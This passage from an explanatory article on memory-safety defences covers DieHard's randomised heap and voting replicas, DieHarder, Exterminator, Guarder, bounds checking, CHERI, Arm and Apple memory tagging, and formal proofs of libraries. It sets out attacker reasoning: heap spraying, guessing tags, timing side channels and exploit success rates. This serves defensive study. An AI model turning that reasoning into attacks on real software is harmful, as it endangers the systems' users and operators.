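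DieHard's protection against double frees fails if the allocator has given the slot to a new object between the two frees. The table then shows the slot as in use, so the second free releases the new object. Silvestro, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Guarder*, describe this problem in their own allocator and say that similar work shares it. In DieHard, the new object has been freed too early, and protection against that error is likely but not guaranteed. The same is true of heap overflows that do not go through the copying functions. DieHard does not protect against stack errors.

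### Replicas that vote

To improve the odds, DieHard can run several copies of the program, called replicas, at once on the same input. Each replica is a separate process with its own random seed, and so has a different heap layout. DieHard compares their output in 4-kilobyte pieces before releasing it. If the outputs differ, DieHard releases one that at least two replicas share and kills the replicas whose output doesn't match. With only two replicas, it could not resolve a difference, so the analysis covers either one replica or at least three.

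This works only if correct replicas produce identical output. DieHard gives every replica the same time when it reads the clock, but the original version could not handle programs that use the network, change files or interact with a user.

Suppose a program contains an overflow. Berger and Zorn call it masked if at least one replica escapes without damage to live data, meaning data the program still needs. They prove that the probability of this is

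1 − [1 − (F/H)^O]^k

where H is the size of the heap, F is the free part of it, O is the number of objects' worth of memory the overflow covers, and k is the number of replicas. A 9-byte overflow across 8-byte objects has O = 2, for example.

In the formula, F/H is the chance that one random slot is empty, so (F/H)^O is the chance that all O slots are empty. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that the overflow damages a given replica. Raising that result to the power k gives the chance that the overflow damages every replica, and subtracting from 1 again gives the chance that at least one replica is undamaged.

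If the heap is one-eighth full, F/H is 7/8, and a single copy survives a one-object overflow with probability 87.5%. With three replicas, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − (1/8)^3, or 99.8%. The table also covers a half-full heap, the fullest that M = 2 allows, and a program with ten separate one-object overflows.

| Heap | One overflow, one copy | One overflow, three replicas | Ten overflows, one copy | Ten overflows, three replicas |
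|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth full | 87.5% | 99.8% | 26% | 60% |
| Half full | 50% | 87.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The ten-overflow figures give the chance that at least one copy of the program survives all ten overflows undamaged. Berger and Zorn suggest multiplying the probabilities for separate errors, but warn that this assumes an independence that may not hold. The warning matters with three replicas because DieHard kills a failed replica and does not replace it, so over time the program runs out of undamaged ones. Multiplying 99.8% by itself ten times gives 98%, which would be right only if three undamaged replicas faced each new overflow.

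The formula also slightly overstates how often the vote succeeds. If two replicas are damaged and crash, DieHard continues with the third. But if they keep running and produce two different wrong outputs, no output has a majority. The chance that at least two of three replicas escape a one-object overflow is 95.7% on the heap that is one-eighth full. For cases where the program later needs the data it wrote out of bounds, Berger and Zorn (2007), in a second article called *DieHard*, add the condition that no new object overwrites that data first.

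For dangling pointers, the probability that the old object is still intact in at least one replica is at least

1 − (A / (F/S))^k

Here A is the number of allocations between the early free and the moment when the program should have freed the object. S is the object's size and F is the free space in its region, both in bytes, so Q = F/S is the number of free slots. The next allocation misses the freed object's slot with probability (Q − 1)/Q. In the worst case the program frees nothing else, so the allocation after that chooses among Q − 1 slots and misses with probability (Q − 2)/(Q − 1). Multiplying these fractions cancels everything except the first denominator and the last numerator, so the object survives A allocations with probability (Q − A)/Q, or 1 − A/Q.

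In its original configuration, DieHard kept at least 16 megabytes free in each region, enough for about 2 million 8-byte objects. If a program running as a single copy frees an object of that size 10,000 allocations too early, the object has a 99.5% chance of surviving intact. For a 256-byte object, there are only 65,536 free slots and the chance falls to 85%. Many conventional allocators reuse the most recently freed block first, so the next request for that size can overwrite the object immediately.

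Extra replicas make uninitialised reads harder to detect. These errors happen when a program reads from a block of memory before writing to it. DieHard fills each replica's memory with different random values, so output that depends on such a read should differ between replicas. It detects the error only if every replica's output is different, because it accepts any output that two of them share. Each extra replica makes it more likely that two will match by chance, as in the birthday problem.

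A read of 4 random bits, all of which affect the output, has 16 possible values. The probability that three replicas all differ is 15/16 × 14/16, or 82%. Adding a fourth replica lowers the probability to 67%, because its value must differ from the other three. With 16 bits, a fourth replica makes little difference, lowering the probability from 99.995% to 99.99%.

### Why the replicas fail independently

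Voting among copies is older than DieHard. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and a voter compares the results. The method assumes that teams working separately make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this on 27 independently written versions of one program, and the experiment is now a standard warning against assuming independence. According to *Probably not*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, it showed that similar errors often arise in independent versions, so extra versions may add to reliability but do not multiply it. Defenders of N-version programming replied that independence could hold if the teams followed better development practices.

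Versions of a program written by separate teams could fail together because some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose 1% of inputs are tricky, half of all teams get those wrong, and every team gets the rest right. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in 40,000. But they fail together on a quarter of the tricky inputs, which is 1 input in 400. Nobody can correct for this in advance without knowing which inputs are tricky, and an attacker might look for them.

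DieHard's replicas all contain the same bug, so in one sense they are less diverse than programs written by different teams. But whether the bug does any harm depends on where objects lie in memory, and each replica chooses its layout at random, independently of the input and the other replicas. For any given input that causes an overflow of O objects, the chance of damage is therefore the same known number in every replica, and multiplying these chances gives the chance that every replica is damaged. Berger and Zorn contrast this with N-version programming, which they say relies on "a conjecture of independence".

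Replicas fail independently only when the harm depends on the memory layout. If a buffer and a variable such as isAdmin belong to the same object, an overflow from the buffer into the variable has the same effect in every replica, as does a mistake in the program's logic. All the replicas then produce the same wrong output, and DieHard releases it. Very large overflows are also likely to damage every replica.

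DieHard also makes its replicas from an existing program, so they add little development cost. N-version programming multiplies that cost, although The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to write many versions cheaply. Whether those versions fail independently again has to be tested, since AI models can share errors, as human teams do.

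### Tests and costs

Berger and Zorn tested DieHard by adding errors to espresso, a benchmark program that allocates memory heavily. In one test, they freed half of all objects ten allocations too early. The program never finished with the standard Linux allocator, but a single copy running under DieHard worked correctly in 9 of 10 runs. In another test, they made 1% of allocations 4 bytes too small, choosing only from requests of at least 32 bytes. The program failed every time with the standard allocator and succeeded in all ten runs with DieHard.

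Their 2007 article repeated these tests, with 100 runs each, on a new version of DieHard whose heap grows as the program needs it. The results were weaker. Espresso finished correctly in 66% of runs with the same kind of overflow and 81% with dangling pointers, even though only 1 object in 200 was freed early in the dangling-pointer test, compared with 1 in 2 before. A second program, cfrac, survived 97% of runs with overflows but only 36% with dangling pointers.

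The smaller heap is a likely reason for the drop. The first version reserved 32 megabytes for each size class, more than nearly all the test programs needed, so its heap was probably much less than half full. Ten runs were also too few to measure a success rate with any precision.

All these results are still far better than the lower bounds the theorems give. The 2007 tests caused hundreds of thousands of errors, and for that many overflows the guaranteed probability of success is almost zero. Berger and Zorn suggest that treating each overflow as a write to a random place is too pessimistic. Rounding up object sizes also helps, because a 40-byte object occupies a 64-byte slot and a short overflow stays in the unused part. The theorems are therefore useful as lower bounds for a few errors, but they are a poor guide to how a program with thousands of errors will behave.

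In *Hardening Software Against Memory Errors and Attacks*, Novark (2011) measured how much a larger heap helps. The table gives the share of 100 espresso runs that produced correct output. The last column is for Archipelago, an allocator that gives every object its own page. Every run failed with the standard Linux allocator.

| Injected error | DieHard, M = 2 | DieHard, M = 1,024 | Archipelago |
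|---|---|---|---|
| 8-byte overflow, 1% of allocations | 29% | 77% | 100% |
| 4-kilobyte overflow, 0.1% of allocations | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| Object freed 5 allocations early, 1% of allocations | 8% | 91% | 29% |
| Object freed 20 allocations early, 0.01% of allocations | 96% | 100% | 98% |

The first row shows how much reliability can slow a program. With a heap 1,024 times larger than needed, about a quarter of the runs still failed, and espresso ran almost three times slower. Archipelago made espresso more than seven times slower, though it slowed two small server programs by less than 3%.

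Real programs seldom contain thousands of active errors. Berger and Zorn tested a version of Squid, a server that stores copies of web pages, in which a malformed request caused an overflow. Squid crashed with the standard allocator and with a garbage collector, which frees memory automatically and so prevents dangling pointers but not overflows. With one copy of DieHard, the overflow had no effect. Two old versions of the Mozilla browser with known overflows failed in all ten attempts without DieHard and survived seven and six attempts with it, although in three of the attempts they survived, an error window appeared when the browser closed.

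On Linux, the original DieHard slowed a general set of benchmarks by 12% on average and programs that allocate heavily by 40%. One program took more than twice as long because its data was spread over so many pages that the processor had to keep looking up their locations. The 2007 version reduced the average slowdowns to 6% and 32%. On Windows XP, DieHard was on average as fast as the standard allocator, even for programs that allocate heavily, and it made one of them 19% faster. Berger and Zorn attribute this to the slowness of the Windows allocator and to a compiler that suited DieHard's code.

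DieHard also increases memory use; Firefox used roughly twice as many pages with it. Running replicas multiplies both memory use and computation, but the replicas can run in parallel on separate processors. On a machine with sixteen processors, running sixteen replicas took about 50% longer than running one.

### From accidents to attackers

An accidental overflow hits memory that nobody chose, whereas an attacker chooses the overflow, arranges the heap beforehand and tries again after a failure. Novark and Berger designed DieHarder, a successor to DieHard, for an attacker who can repeat the attack and make the program allocate and free objects at will. Attackers can try repeatedly against a server that restarts after a crash. In a browser, they can control the heap because a script on a web page can create as many objects as they want, but they may get only one try, since the user may never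 load the page again after a crash.

Novark and Berger compared allocators by two kinds of entropy. Placement entropy measures how hard it is to predict a new object's location, which matters for overflows. Reuse entropy measures how hard it is to predict when the allocator will reuse a freed block, which matters for dangling pointers.

| Allocator | Placement entropy | Reuse entropy |
|---|---|---|
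| Windows, Linux and FreeBSD | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| OpenBSD | 4 bits | 5.4 bits |
| DieHarder | grows with the logarithm of the number of objects | grows with the logarithm of the number of objects |

OpenBSD's allocator places each new object at random in one of the first 16 free slots on a page, which gives 4 bits of entropy. To delay reuse, it puts each freed block in a random position of a 16-place waiting list, and the block it replaces becomes available. A freed block has a 96% chance of leaving the list within the next 50 frees.

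DieHarder chooses at random among all free slots of the right size. With N objects on the heap, a short overflow has a chance of the order of 1/N of hitting a particular target, or one in several thousand for 10,000 objects.

An attacker can have better odds than the 1 in 16 that four bits suggest, because a long overflow doesn't have to start right next to its target. If the attacker gets the buffer and its target onto the same OpenBSD page, the target lies after the buffer half the time, and an overflow that runs to the end of the page will reach it.

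DieHarder limits long overflows by scattering its pages over a large range of addresses. The page after each one is then probably unmapped, and an overflow that runs into an unmapped page crashes the program. DieHard lacked this protection because it kept each region at contiguous addresses. A crash is the right result when a program is under attack, but not when it has an innocent bug. Novark acknowledges this tension between resisting attackers and tolerating errors.

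DieHard's random placement created a new problem. A conventional allocator would reuse the same block each time an attacker allocated and freed an object. In DieHard, each copy lands somewhere else and leaves its contents behind, so an attacker who can keep only one object alive at a time could still gradually fill the free part of the heap with hostile data. To prevent this, DieHarder overwrites every object with random values when the program frees it.

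Randomness helps least against attacks on dangling pointers. An attacker who wants to occupy a freed slot can keep allocating objects until one lands there, and these allocations are all valid and don't risk a crash. Novark and Berger say that random reuse can still help if the attacker has only one chance to make the program use the old pointer, because the attacker must then act without knowing whether the slot is occupied.

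In its developers' tests, DieHarder was on average 20% slower than OpenBSD's allocator on benchmarks that keep the processor busy. Most programs slowed by less than 2%, but the worst affected took more than twice as long. Loading 20 web pages in Firefox took 41.6 seconds with DieHarder and 44.2 with the Linux allocator, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Buying time for a repair

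Novark and Berger accept that an attacker with any chance of success will eventually succeed. They argue that a lower chance per attempt gives defenders time to fix the bug. The 163 days of guessing on a 64-bit system would give defenders time in the same way.

The heap's own entropy delays an attacker for much less time than that. At the Apache experiment's rate of 150 attempts a second, and assuming a new layout after every crash, an attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance would succeed after 67 seconds on average, and one with a 1 in a million chance after less than two hours. Repairs take longer. Novark, Berger and Zorn (2008), in *Exterminator*, cite an estimate by the security company Symantec that a patch for a critical memory error took 28 days on average. At the same rate, an attacker could make 363 million attempts in that time, enough for an 8% chance of success even against 32 bits of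 entropy.

The argument therefore holds only if there is a second obstacle, such as ASLR, or a limit on attempts. If the server allowed only four crashes a day, an attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on each attempt would take almost seven years on average. Novark and Berger doubted the value of monitoring and pointed instead to systems that repair the memory error automatically.

Exterminator, one of these systems, uses the random layouts to find the bug. It fills free memory with a random pattern, so an overflow into free space leaves visible damage. A single snapshot of the heap shows the damage but not its source, since almost any object in front of it could have overflowed. Exterminator therefore runs the program again with a different layout and compares snapshots. The object that overflowed must be the same distance from the damage each time, while the distances of other objects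 usually change. With two snapshots, about one other object is expected to match by coincidence. With three, the expected number is about 1 divided by the number of objects on the heap.

Once Exterminator has found the source of an overflow, it makes every object allocated at that point in the program large enough to contain the overflow. For dangling pointers, it delays freeing the object. In Squid, Exterminator found the source of the overflow after three runs and fixed it with 6 bytes of padding. It also needed three snapshots for each of 30 overflows that the researchers added to espresso. Where runs cannot be repeated exactly, Exterminator collects statistics over many runs. It located the Mozilla overflow after 23 runs in one scenario and 34 in another. Exterminator slowed programs by 25% on average.

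A repair after a few dozen attempts changes the arithmetic completely. If the attacker gets 34 tries at a 1 in 10,000 chance, the probability of success is 0.3%. At 1 in 16, it would still be 89%, so entropy matters even with a fast repair. These figures assume that Exterminator can locate a deliberate attack as quickly as an ordinary bug, which the tests did not cover. An overflow that overwrites most of the heap destroys the evidence, and Exterminator does not handle reads outside an object at all. (Windows later gained a feature with a related aim, the Fault-Tolerant Heap.)

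### Low and unstable entropy

Eight years after DieHarder, Silvestro and colleagues examined how much entropy secure allocators provide in practice. FreeGuard, then a recent and fast design, had about 2 bits. OpenBSD had up to 10 bits for 16-byte objects but at most 3 for objects of 2,048 bytes. DieHarder's entropy depended on the program. For 1-kilobyte objects, it was 13.3 bits (about 10,000 possible places) in one benchmark and 4.8 bits (about 28) in another. An attacker can choose the size class with the least protection, so a high average gives little assurance.

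This happens because DieHarder's entropy grows with the number of objects, so a size class that a program rarely uses has few slots to choose from. Silvestro and colleagues' allocator, Guarder, always keeps at least a chosen number of candidate slots for each size class. At the default setting, it provided 9.89 bits of entropy for every size class, slowed programs by 3% on average and used 27% more memory. DieHarder still had more entropy for the four smallest size classes.

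Silvestro and colleagues also found DieHarder much slower than its designers, Novark and Berger, had. Programs took 74% longer on average with DieHarder than with the standard Linux allocator, and one took more than nine times as long. Novark and Berger had used OpenBSD's allocator as their baseline. Silvestro and colleagues also deliberately chose programs that do several things at once, and the parts of these programs have to wait for one another to use DieHarder's shared heap. DieHarder also had to search for the right record each time a program freed an object.

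Stable entropy is an improvement, but 9.89 bits is not much. Silvestro and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 891 tries on average to exploit a dangling pointer, which would take six seconds at the speed of the Apache experiment. They expect many wrong guesses to hit inaccessible pages scattered through the heap and crash the program, but this stops an attacker only if somebody responds to the crashes.

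Guarder and FreeGuard gave the same results in tests on ten real bugs, even though their entropy differs by almost 8 bits. The researchers acknowledge that these mostly fixed test cases cannot show the benefit of higher entropy.

One of the ten was Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let anyone on the internet read a server's memory beyond the end of a buffer. DieHarder and OpenBSD's allocator leaked the data. Guarder and FreeGuard had a 10% chance of stopping the read, because they made about one memory page in ten inaccessible. Random placement changes which data lies beyond the buffer, but an attacker looking for anything valuable can send the request again.

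## Bounds checking and memory-safe code

A bounds check would have stopped Heartbleed on every request. An attacker who repeats a bad request gets the same result each time, and there is no secret to guess or leak. The check adds a small amount of work to each access, and when an access fails the check, the program stops or has to handle an error.

### One access out of range

Suppose a program keeps four test scores in an array that starts at address 1000. Each score takes four bytes, so the score with index i is at address 1000 + 4i, and the valid indices are 0 to 3. Another object, holding two account balances, starts right after the array, at address 1016. Because of a bug, the program tries to store the value 7 at index 5.

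In ordinary C, the processor computes the address 1000 + 4 × 5 = 1020 and writes the 7 there, overwriting the second balance. Nothing visible happens until the program later uses that balance and goes wrong.

A checked program first tests whether the index, 5, is less than the array's length, 4. It isn't, so the program stops before writing. The same comparison catches negative indices if the program treats the index as an unsigned number. A 32-bit −1 then becomes 4,294,967,295, which isn't less than 4 either.

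Under DieHard, the array sits in a random 16-byte slot and the write lands in the slot after it. If that slot is empty, the program keeps running correctly, and a later read of index 5 returns the 7. If the slot is in use, the write damages whatever is there, as in ordinary C, but the damaged data differs from run to run.

A bounds-checked program blocks an out-of-bounds read. In ordinary C, the read returns the neighbouring object's data, and under DieHard it returns whatever the next slot contains, which may be private.

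A program can also keep the checks but continue running when one fails. Berger and Zorn describe "failure-oblivious" systems, which drop illegal writes and make up values for illegal reads. They object that programmers then have no assurance that the program is still running correctly.

A bounds check can block an out-of-bounds write even if nobody understands the bug that causes it. Carlini and colleagues report a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video library. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice here". An attacker can build a frame with so many slices that one of them is numbered 65,535. The decoder then treats a nonexistent neighbour as real and writes outside its buffer. Every human reviewer and automated test had missed this flaw since 2010. A bounds check would have blocked the write, though the video would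 still have failed to play.

### Where the bounds are kept

A C pointer holds only an address. Nothing in it distinguishes an array of four scores from an array of four hundred, so a program that checks bounds has to get the size from somewhere else.

One solution is to store the bounds beside the pointer. CCured, which Necula, McPeak and Weimer published in 2002, analysed a C program and sorted its pointers by use. Pointers that only ever referred to a single item needed little checking, while those that moved through an array became "fat" pointers, which carried the start and end of the array along with the address. Fat pointers take up more memory, which changes the layout of data structures so that they no longer match the layout ordinary libraries use.

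SoftBound, a 2009 system by Nagarakatte and colleagues, avoided this by keeping the bounds in a separate table. Data structures keep their layout, but the program also has to look up the bounds whenever it loads a pointer from memory.

A program often already has the length it needs for a bounds check. A C++ vector, the language's standard growable array, records how many items it holds, so the library can check each index against it. C functions commonly take a pointer and a length as separate arguments. Clang, a widely used C compiler, has a bounds-safety extension that lets programmers declare which variable holds the length for which pointer, and the compiler then inserts the checks. Rust passes a pointer and a length as a single value called a slice.

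CHERI moves bounds checking into the processor. A pointer grows from 64 to 128 bits and contains a compressed form of its own bounds, which the processor checks at every access. Each pointer also has a hidden validity bit. If an attacker overwrites part of a pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the bit and the pointer stops working, so the attacker can't forge one. Fil-C, a recent compiler and runtime for existing C and C++ programs, aims for similar protection in software by keeping each pointer's bounds where the program can't overwrite them.

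The protection all these methods give depends on what the bounds cover. If they cover a whole structure, an overflow from a buffer into an isAdmin field in the same structure passes the check. Some systems can narrow the bounds to a single field, but C programs sometimes move a pointer from one field to another on purpose, and narrower bounds would break them.

### Freed memory passes the check

Suppose the program frees the array of scores but keeps the old pointer. The allocator then gives addresses 1000 to 1015 to another part of the program, which stores a password there. If the program reads index 2 through the old pointer, the check compares 2 with 4 and allows the read. The bounds still have the same start and length, and they don't record that the memory now belongs to another part of the program.

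CCured and Fil-C use a garbage collector, which prevents old pointers from reaching reused memory by not reusing a block while any pointer to it remains. CETS, a companion to SoftBound, gives every allocation a unique number and checks that the pointer's number is still current. On CHERI, software can hold back freed blocks, search memory for old pointers to them, disable those pointers and only then reuse the blocks.

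Rust does most of its memory-safety checking before the program runs. Each value has one owner and is freed when that owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow a reference to it, but the compiler rejects any program in which a reference might outlive the value, so references need no lifetime check at run time. The compiler also rejects some safe programs, which programmers then have to restructure.

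Memory safety covers more than these two kinds of error. A presentation by Google (2025) also lists uninitialised reads, treating data of one type as another, and data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once without coordinating.

### What the checks cost

Early tools were far too slow for everyday use. Berger and Zorn report that Purify and Valgrind, which find memory errors during testing, slowed programs by a factor of 2 to 25. CCured and SoftBound were much faster, but still slow enough to deter programmers who chose C for its speed.

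| Approach | Where the bounds are | Protects freed memory? | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCured | beside the pointers that need them | yes, with a garbage collector | 0–150% |
| SoftBound | separate table | no | 67% on average, or 22% if it checks only writes |
| SoftBound with CETS | separate table | yes | 116% on average |
| Clang's bounds-safety extension | in a variable the programmer names | no | about 5% on small benchmarks |
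| Google's hardened C++ library | inside the container | no | 0.3% on average |
| Fil-C | hidden from the program | yes, with a garbage collector | often 1.5 to 4 times as long |
| CHERI | inside the pointer | with extra software | about 15% on Arm's Morello prototype |

The figures come from different programs and machines, so small differences between rows mean little. Most of the gap between SoftBound's 67% and Google's 0.3% reflects how much each system checks. SoftBound checks every access through every pointer. Google hardened libc++, a version of the C++ standard library, so that it checks accesses through the library's own containers. If a program takes a plain pointer into a vector and moves it past the end, the library doesn't check accesses through that pointer.

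*C++26* (2026), an article on the new C++ standard, reports that Google applied the hardened library to hundreds of millions of lines of code and, even with partial coverage, found more than 1,000 bugs, some of them security-critical. The standard now includes a common version of this hardening, which previously differed between libraries.

Google (2024) reported that removing one unnecessary check cut the average overhead from 0.35% to 0.3%, and that compiling with data on how programs run also helped. At 0.3%, a job that needs 1,000 machines needs three more. That is trivial for most users, though Google described the total across its systems as a substantial commitment of computing resources.

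There is no comparable figure for Rust, because the programs compared are usually written by different people as well as in different languages. Rust checks bounds at run time, but the compiler removes checks it can prove unnecessary, for example in a loop that never goes past the end of an array. For an existing C++ program, rewriting the code is a larger burden than running the checks. According to its 2025 presentation, Google has about a billion lines of C++ in a million source files, with some 10 million pointer declarations. A Google paper on the same problem nevertheless concludes that only comprehensive adoption of memory-safe languages can provide high assurance. Hardening a library takes much less work per line, but the guarantee covers container accesses, not the whole program.

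### Memory tagging, the case in between

Memory tagging is partly a randomised defence and partly a deterministic guarantee. In Arm's version, each 16-byte block of memory has a 4-bit tag, and each pointer carries another in its unused top bits. The processor compares the two. Four bits allow only 16 values, as 8kSec's *Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on iOS Deep Dive* explains, so if tags are random, about one in 16 wrong accesses gets through.

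If an allocator always gives adjacent objects different tags, the write to index 5 in the earlier example fails every time, because the pointer carries the tag of the scores and the balances have a different one. A write to index 1,000 could still succeed, because it would land on a distant object whose tag might match.

The same trick works for freed memory. Suppose that each time a block changes hands, the allocator picks at random among the 15 tags that differ from the current one. Let p(k) be the chance that the block has its original tag again after k changes. For the original tag to be back after k + 1 changes, the block must have had some other tag after k changes, and the allocator must then have picked the original out of 15:

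p(k + 1) = (1 − p(k)) / 15

After one change, an old pointer always fails. After two, it has a 1 in 15 (6.7%) chance of working, and after three, a 6.2% chance. The chance then settles at 1 in 16, or 6.25%. An attacker who can make the program reuse the block one more time before using the old pointer therefore faces a probabilistic protection instead of a guaranteed one.

One chance in 16 is poor protection for a server that restarts after every crash. At the Apache experiment's rate of 150 attempts a second, an attacker would succeed in about a tenth of a second on average. As with ASLR, the protection is much better if somebody responds to the crashes. It is also better against the many attacks that need several wrong accesses. If an attack needs three and their tags match independently, it works once in 4,096 attempts.

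Knowing the tags doesn't help an attacker overflow into a neighbouring object, because the pointer still carries the wrong tag. But the attacker can choose a distant object whose tag matches, or wait until a freed block has the right tag again, which raises the chance of success from 1 in 16 to a certainty. An attacker who can also alter pointers can write in the tag they need.

### How Apple keeps the tags secret

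Apple introduced a defence built on tagging with the iPhone 17 in 2025. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains that the company found Arm's original design too weak to use against attackers and worked with Arm on an enhanced version. In the original, for example, the processor did not check accesses to untagged memory such as global variables, so an attacker could overflow from a tagged object into that memory. Arm's design can also run in a mode that reports a mismatch only some time after the access, which gives an attacker time to act. Apple uses only the mode that blocks the access immediately.

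Apple's allocators already place objects of different types on different memory pages, which makes it hard for an attacker to replace a freed object with one of a more useful type. These pages are 16 kilobytes, too large to separate small objects of the same type from each other. Apple uses tags to separate these objects, and limiting tags to small objects also reduces the overhead of checking.

The hardest part is hiding the tags from side channels. Modern processors predict which instructions come next and start running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can still affect the timing of later operations. An attacker could use these timing differences to test a tag without causing a crash, which is the main drawback of guessing. Researchers demonstrated this on Google's Pixel phones in the TikTag and StickyTags papers. Apple's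 engineers designed their processor so that tag values can't influence this early execution.

Apple's defences against two other routes of attack are less absolute. The first route is predicting the tags, which come from a pseudo-random generator. An attacker might learn to predict its output, so the system frequently gives it new starting values. The second is Spectre variant 1, in which an attacker tricks the processor into guessing wrongly and reading memory it shouldn't. General fixes are too slow, so Apple's fix limits how far such a read can reach. Apple estimates that an attacker would typically need 25 or more vulnerable code sequences to have better than a 95% chance of a usable one. The tags themselves are stored where they remain protected even if an attacker takes over the kernel.

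Apple's own attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025. It took real exploit chains that had worked against earlier iPhones and tried to adapt them, swapping in new bugs where old ones no longer worked, but could not rebuild any of them. This is better evidence than testing old attacks unchanged, because the team tried to get around the new defence, although the company that built the defence also ran the test. Apple acknowledges that the design does not stop overflows inside a single allocation, so the buffer next to isAdmin remains a problem, although Apple calls such bugs extremely rare.

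### Code outside the guarantee

Memory-safe languages let programmers bypass the safety rules, because some jobs can't be done otherwise. In Rust, a block marked "unsafe" can use raw pointers. Java and Python have similar features.

Carlini and colleagues report a flaw that Mythos Preview found in a virtual machine monitor, the program that lets several customers of a cloud provider share one computer while keeping them apart. The developers wrote the monitor in a memory-safe language, but it still needs some unsafe operations because it has to deal with hardware, which works with raw addresses. The flaw is in one of these operations, and it lets a malicious customer's virtual machine write out of bounds in the monitor's own memory. An attacker can easily crash the host this way. Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working exploit, though Carlini and colleagues thought it could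 conceivably form part of a longer attack.

The case suggests that writing a program in a safe language does not guarantee that it is safe. But reviewers know to look for such flaws in unsafe blocks, whereas in a C program any line that uses a pointer might contain one. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a contest with Amazon's cloud division, launched in November 2024, that takes advantage of this to verify the library on which nearly all Rust programs depend.

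A program with no unsafe code can still run on unsafe software. Most Python runs on CPython, an interpreter written in C. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and prove properties of them. With 16% of CPython done, the work had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of those bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Similarly, JavaScript is memory-safe, but browsers compile it into machine code as it runs to make it faster, and if the compiler wrongly leaves out a check, memory safety is no longer guaranteed.

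The guarantee does not cover logic errors. Carlini and colleagues found login systems that let people in without a password and others that let strangers make themselves administrators. Every memory access in such a program can be valid. Logic errors are also harder to find than memory errors. A memory error breaks a rule that applies to all programs, so a tool can recognise one automatically, and all 112 memory errors that an earlier Claude model reported in Firefox were real. But whether a login page should have let someone in depends on what its developers intended. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of searching for logic errors with language models and found that the simplest worked best.

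### When the check fails

A failed check usually stops the program, turning a possible break-in into an outage, which is clearly better for most programs. But a program that has run for years with a harmless overflow will start to crash once its developers switch on the checks. Google therefore enabled its hardened library first in tests, which exposed hundreds of bugs, then in pre-production systems, and finally for real users. Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov (2025), in *Practical Security in Production*, still argue for enabling the checks in production, where real inputs reach code that tests don't.

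A crash can be serious even in a memory-safe language. On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had a major outage after one of its systems produced a configuration file with more entries than a program had room for. The program, written in Rust, detected the problem and did not write past the end of its memory. But its developers had written no way to handle the error, so it stopped on machines around the world. The mistake resembles CrowdStrike's. In both cases, a check could have prevented the outage only if the program could also reject the bad file and carry on with the old one.

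### Proofs for 123 libraries

A proof can remove the need to stop the program by showing in advance that no input leads to an invalid memory access. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

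The project started with fuzz tests that developers had already written. A fuzz test feeds a library huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Even a fast one covers very little, since trying all 2^64 possible eight-byte inputs at a million a second would take more than 580,000 years. The project turned each test into a claim that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, a long-established proof checker, verified them. A wrong proof would fail the check, so the result doesn't depend on Claude having reasoned well.

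The proofs can be very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Attempts to prove a library correct also reveal bugs. According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a common library for reading XML files. In those cases the proof covers only the repaired code, so anyone running the old version still has the bug.

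EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists other limits. The proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, and a program that calls a library in some other way may reach code they don't cover. They assume a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most servers and phones have x86 or Arm processors, so they run different machine code from the code Claude proved safe. A library proved never to crash can also still return wrong answers.

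A compiler bug can't undermine a proof about compiled code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for a similar project on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but far more widely used. Such a proof still requires trust in the model of the machine, the proof checker and the statement proved. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that this is a lot to trust, and that people should stop calling software "formally verified" without saying which properties they mean.

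A test of another proved program supports Keles. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million runs of a compression program that AI agents had written and proved in Lean. The proved code had no memory errors. The two bugs found were outside what the proofs covered, and one was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on.

Proofs can also cover some logic errors, if someone specifies what the program should do. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved properties of the encryption code in the messaging app Signal, for instance that stealing the current keys does not reveal earlier messages. The proofs apply to unmodified machine code for Arm processors. The team's agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer can check. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that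 describe the processor and the properties, and people have to judge whether those lines are right.

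## How widely and how fast each kind of protection was adopted

ASLR reached most major operating systems within about twelve years of PaX introducing it. Bounds checks are about forty years older than ASLR, yet most C and C++ code still runs without them. Full heap randomisation, as in DieHard, hardly spread.

### From PaX to the kernel

PaX was a patch that Linux users had to apply themselves. OpenBSD built address randomisation into its standard system in 2003. Linux followed in June 2005 with version 2.6.12 (Müller, 2008, *ASLR Smack & Laugh Reference*). Windows Vista added it in 2006, but only for programs that developers had linked with support for it.

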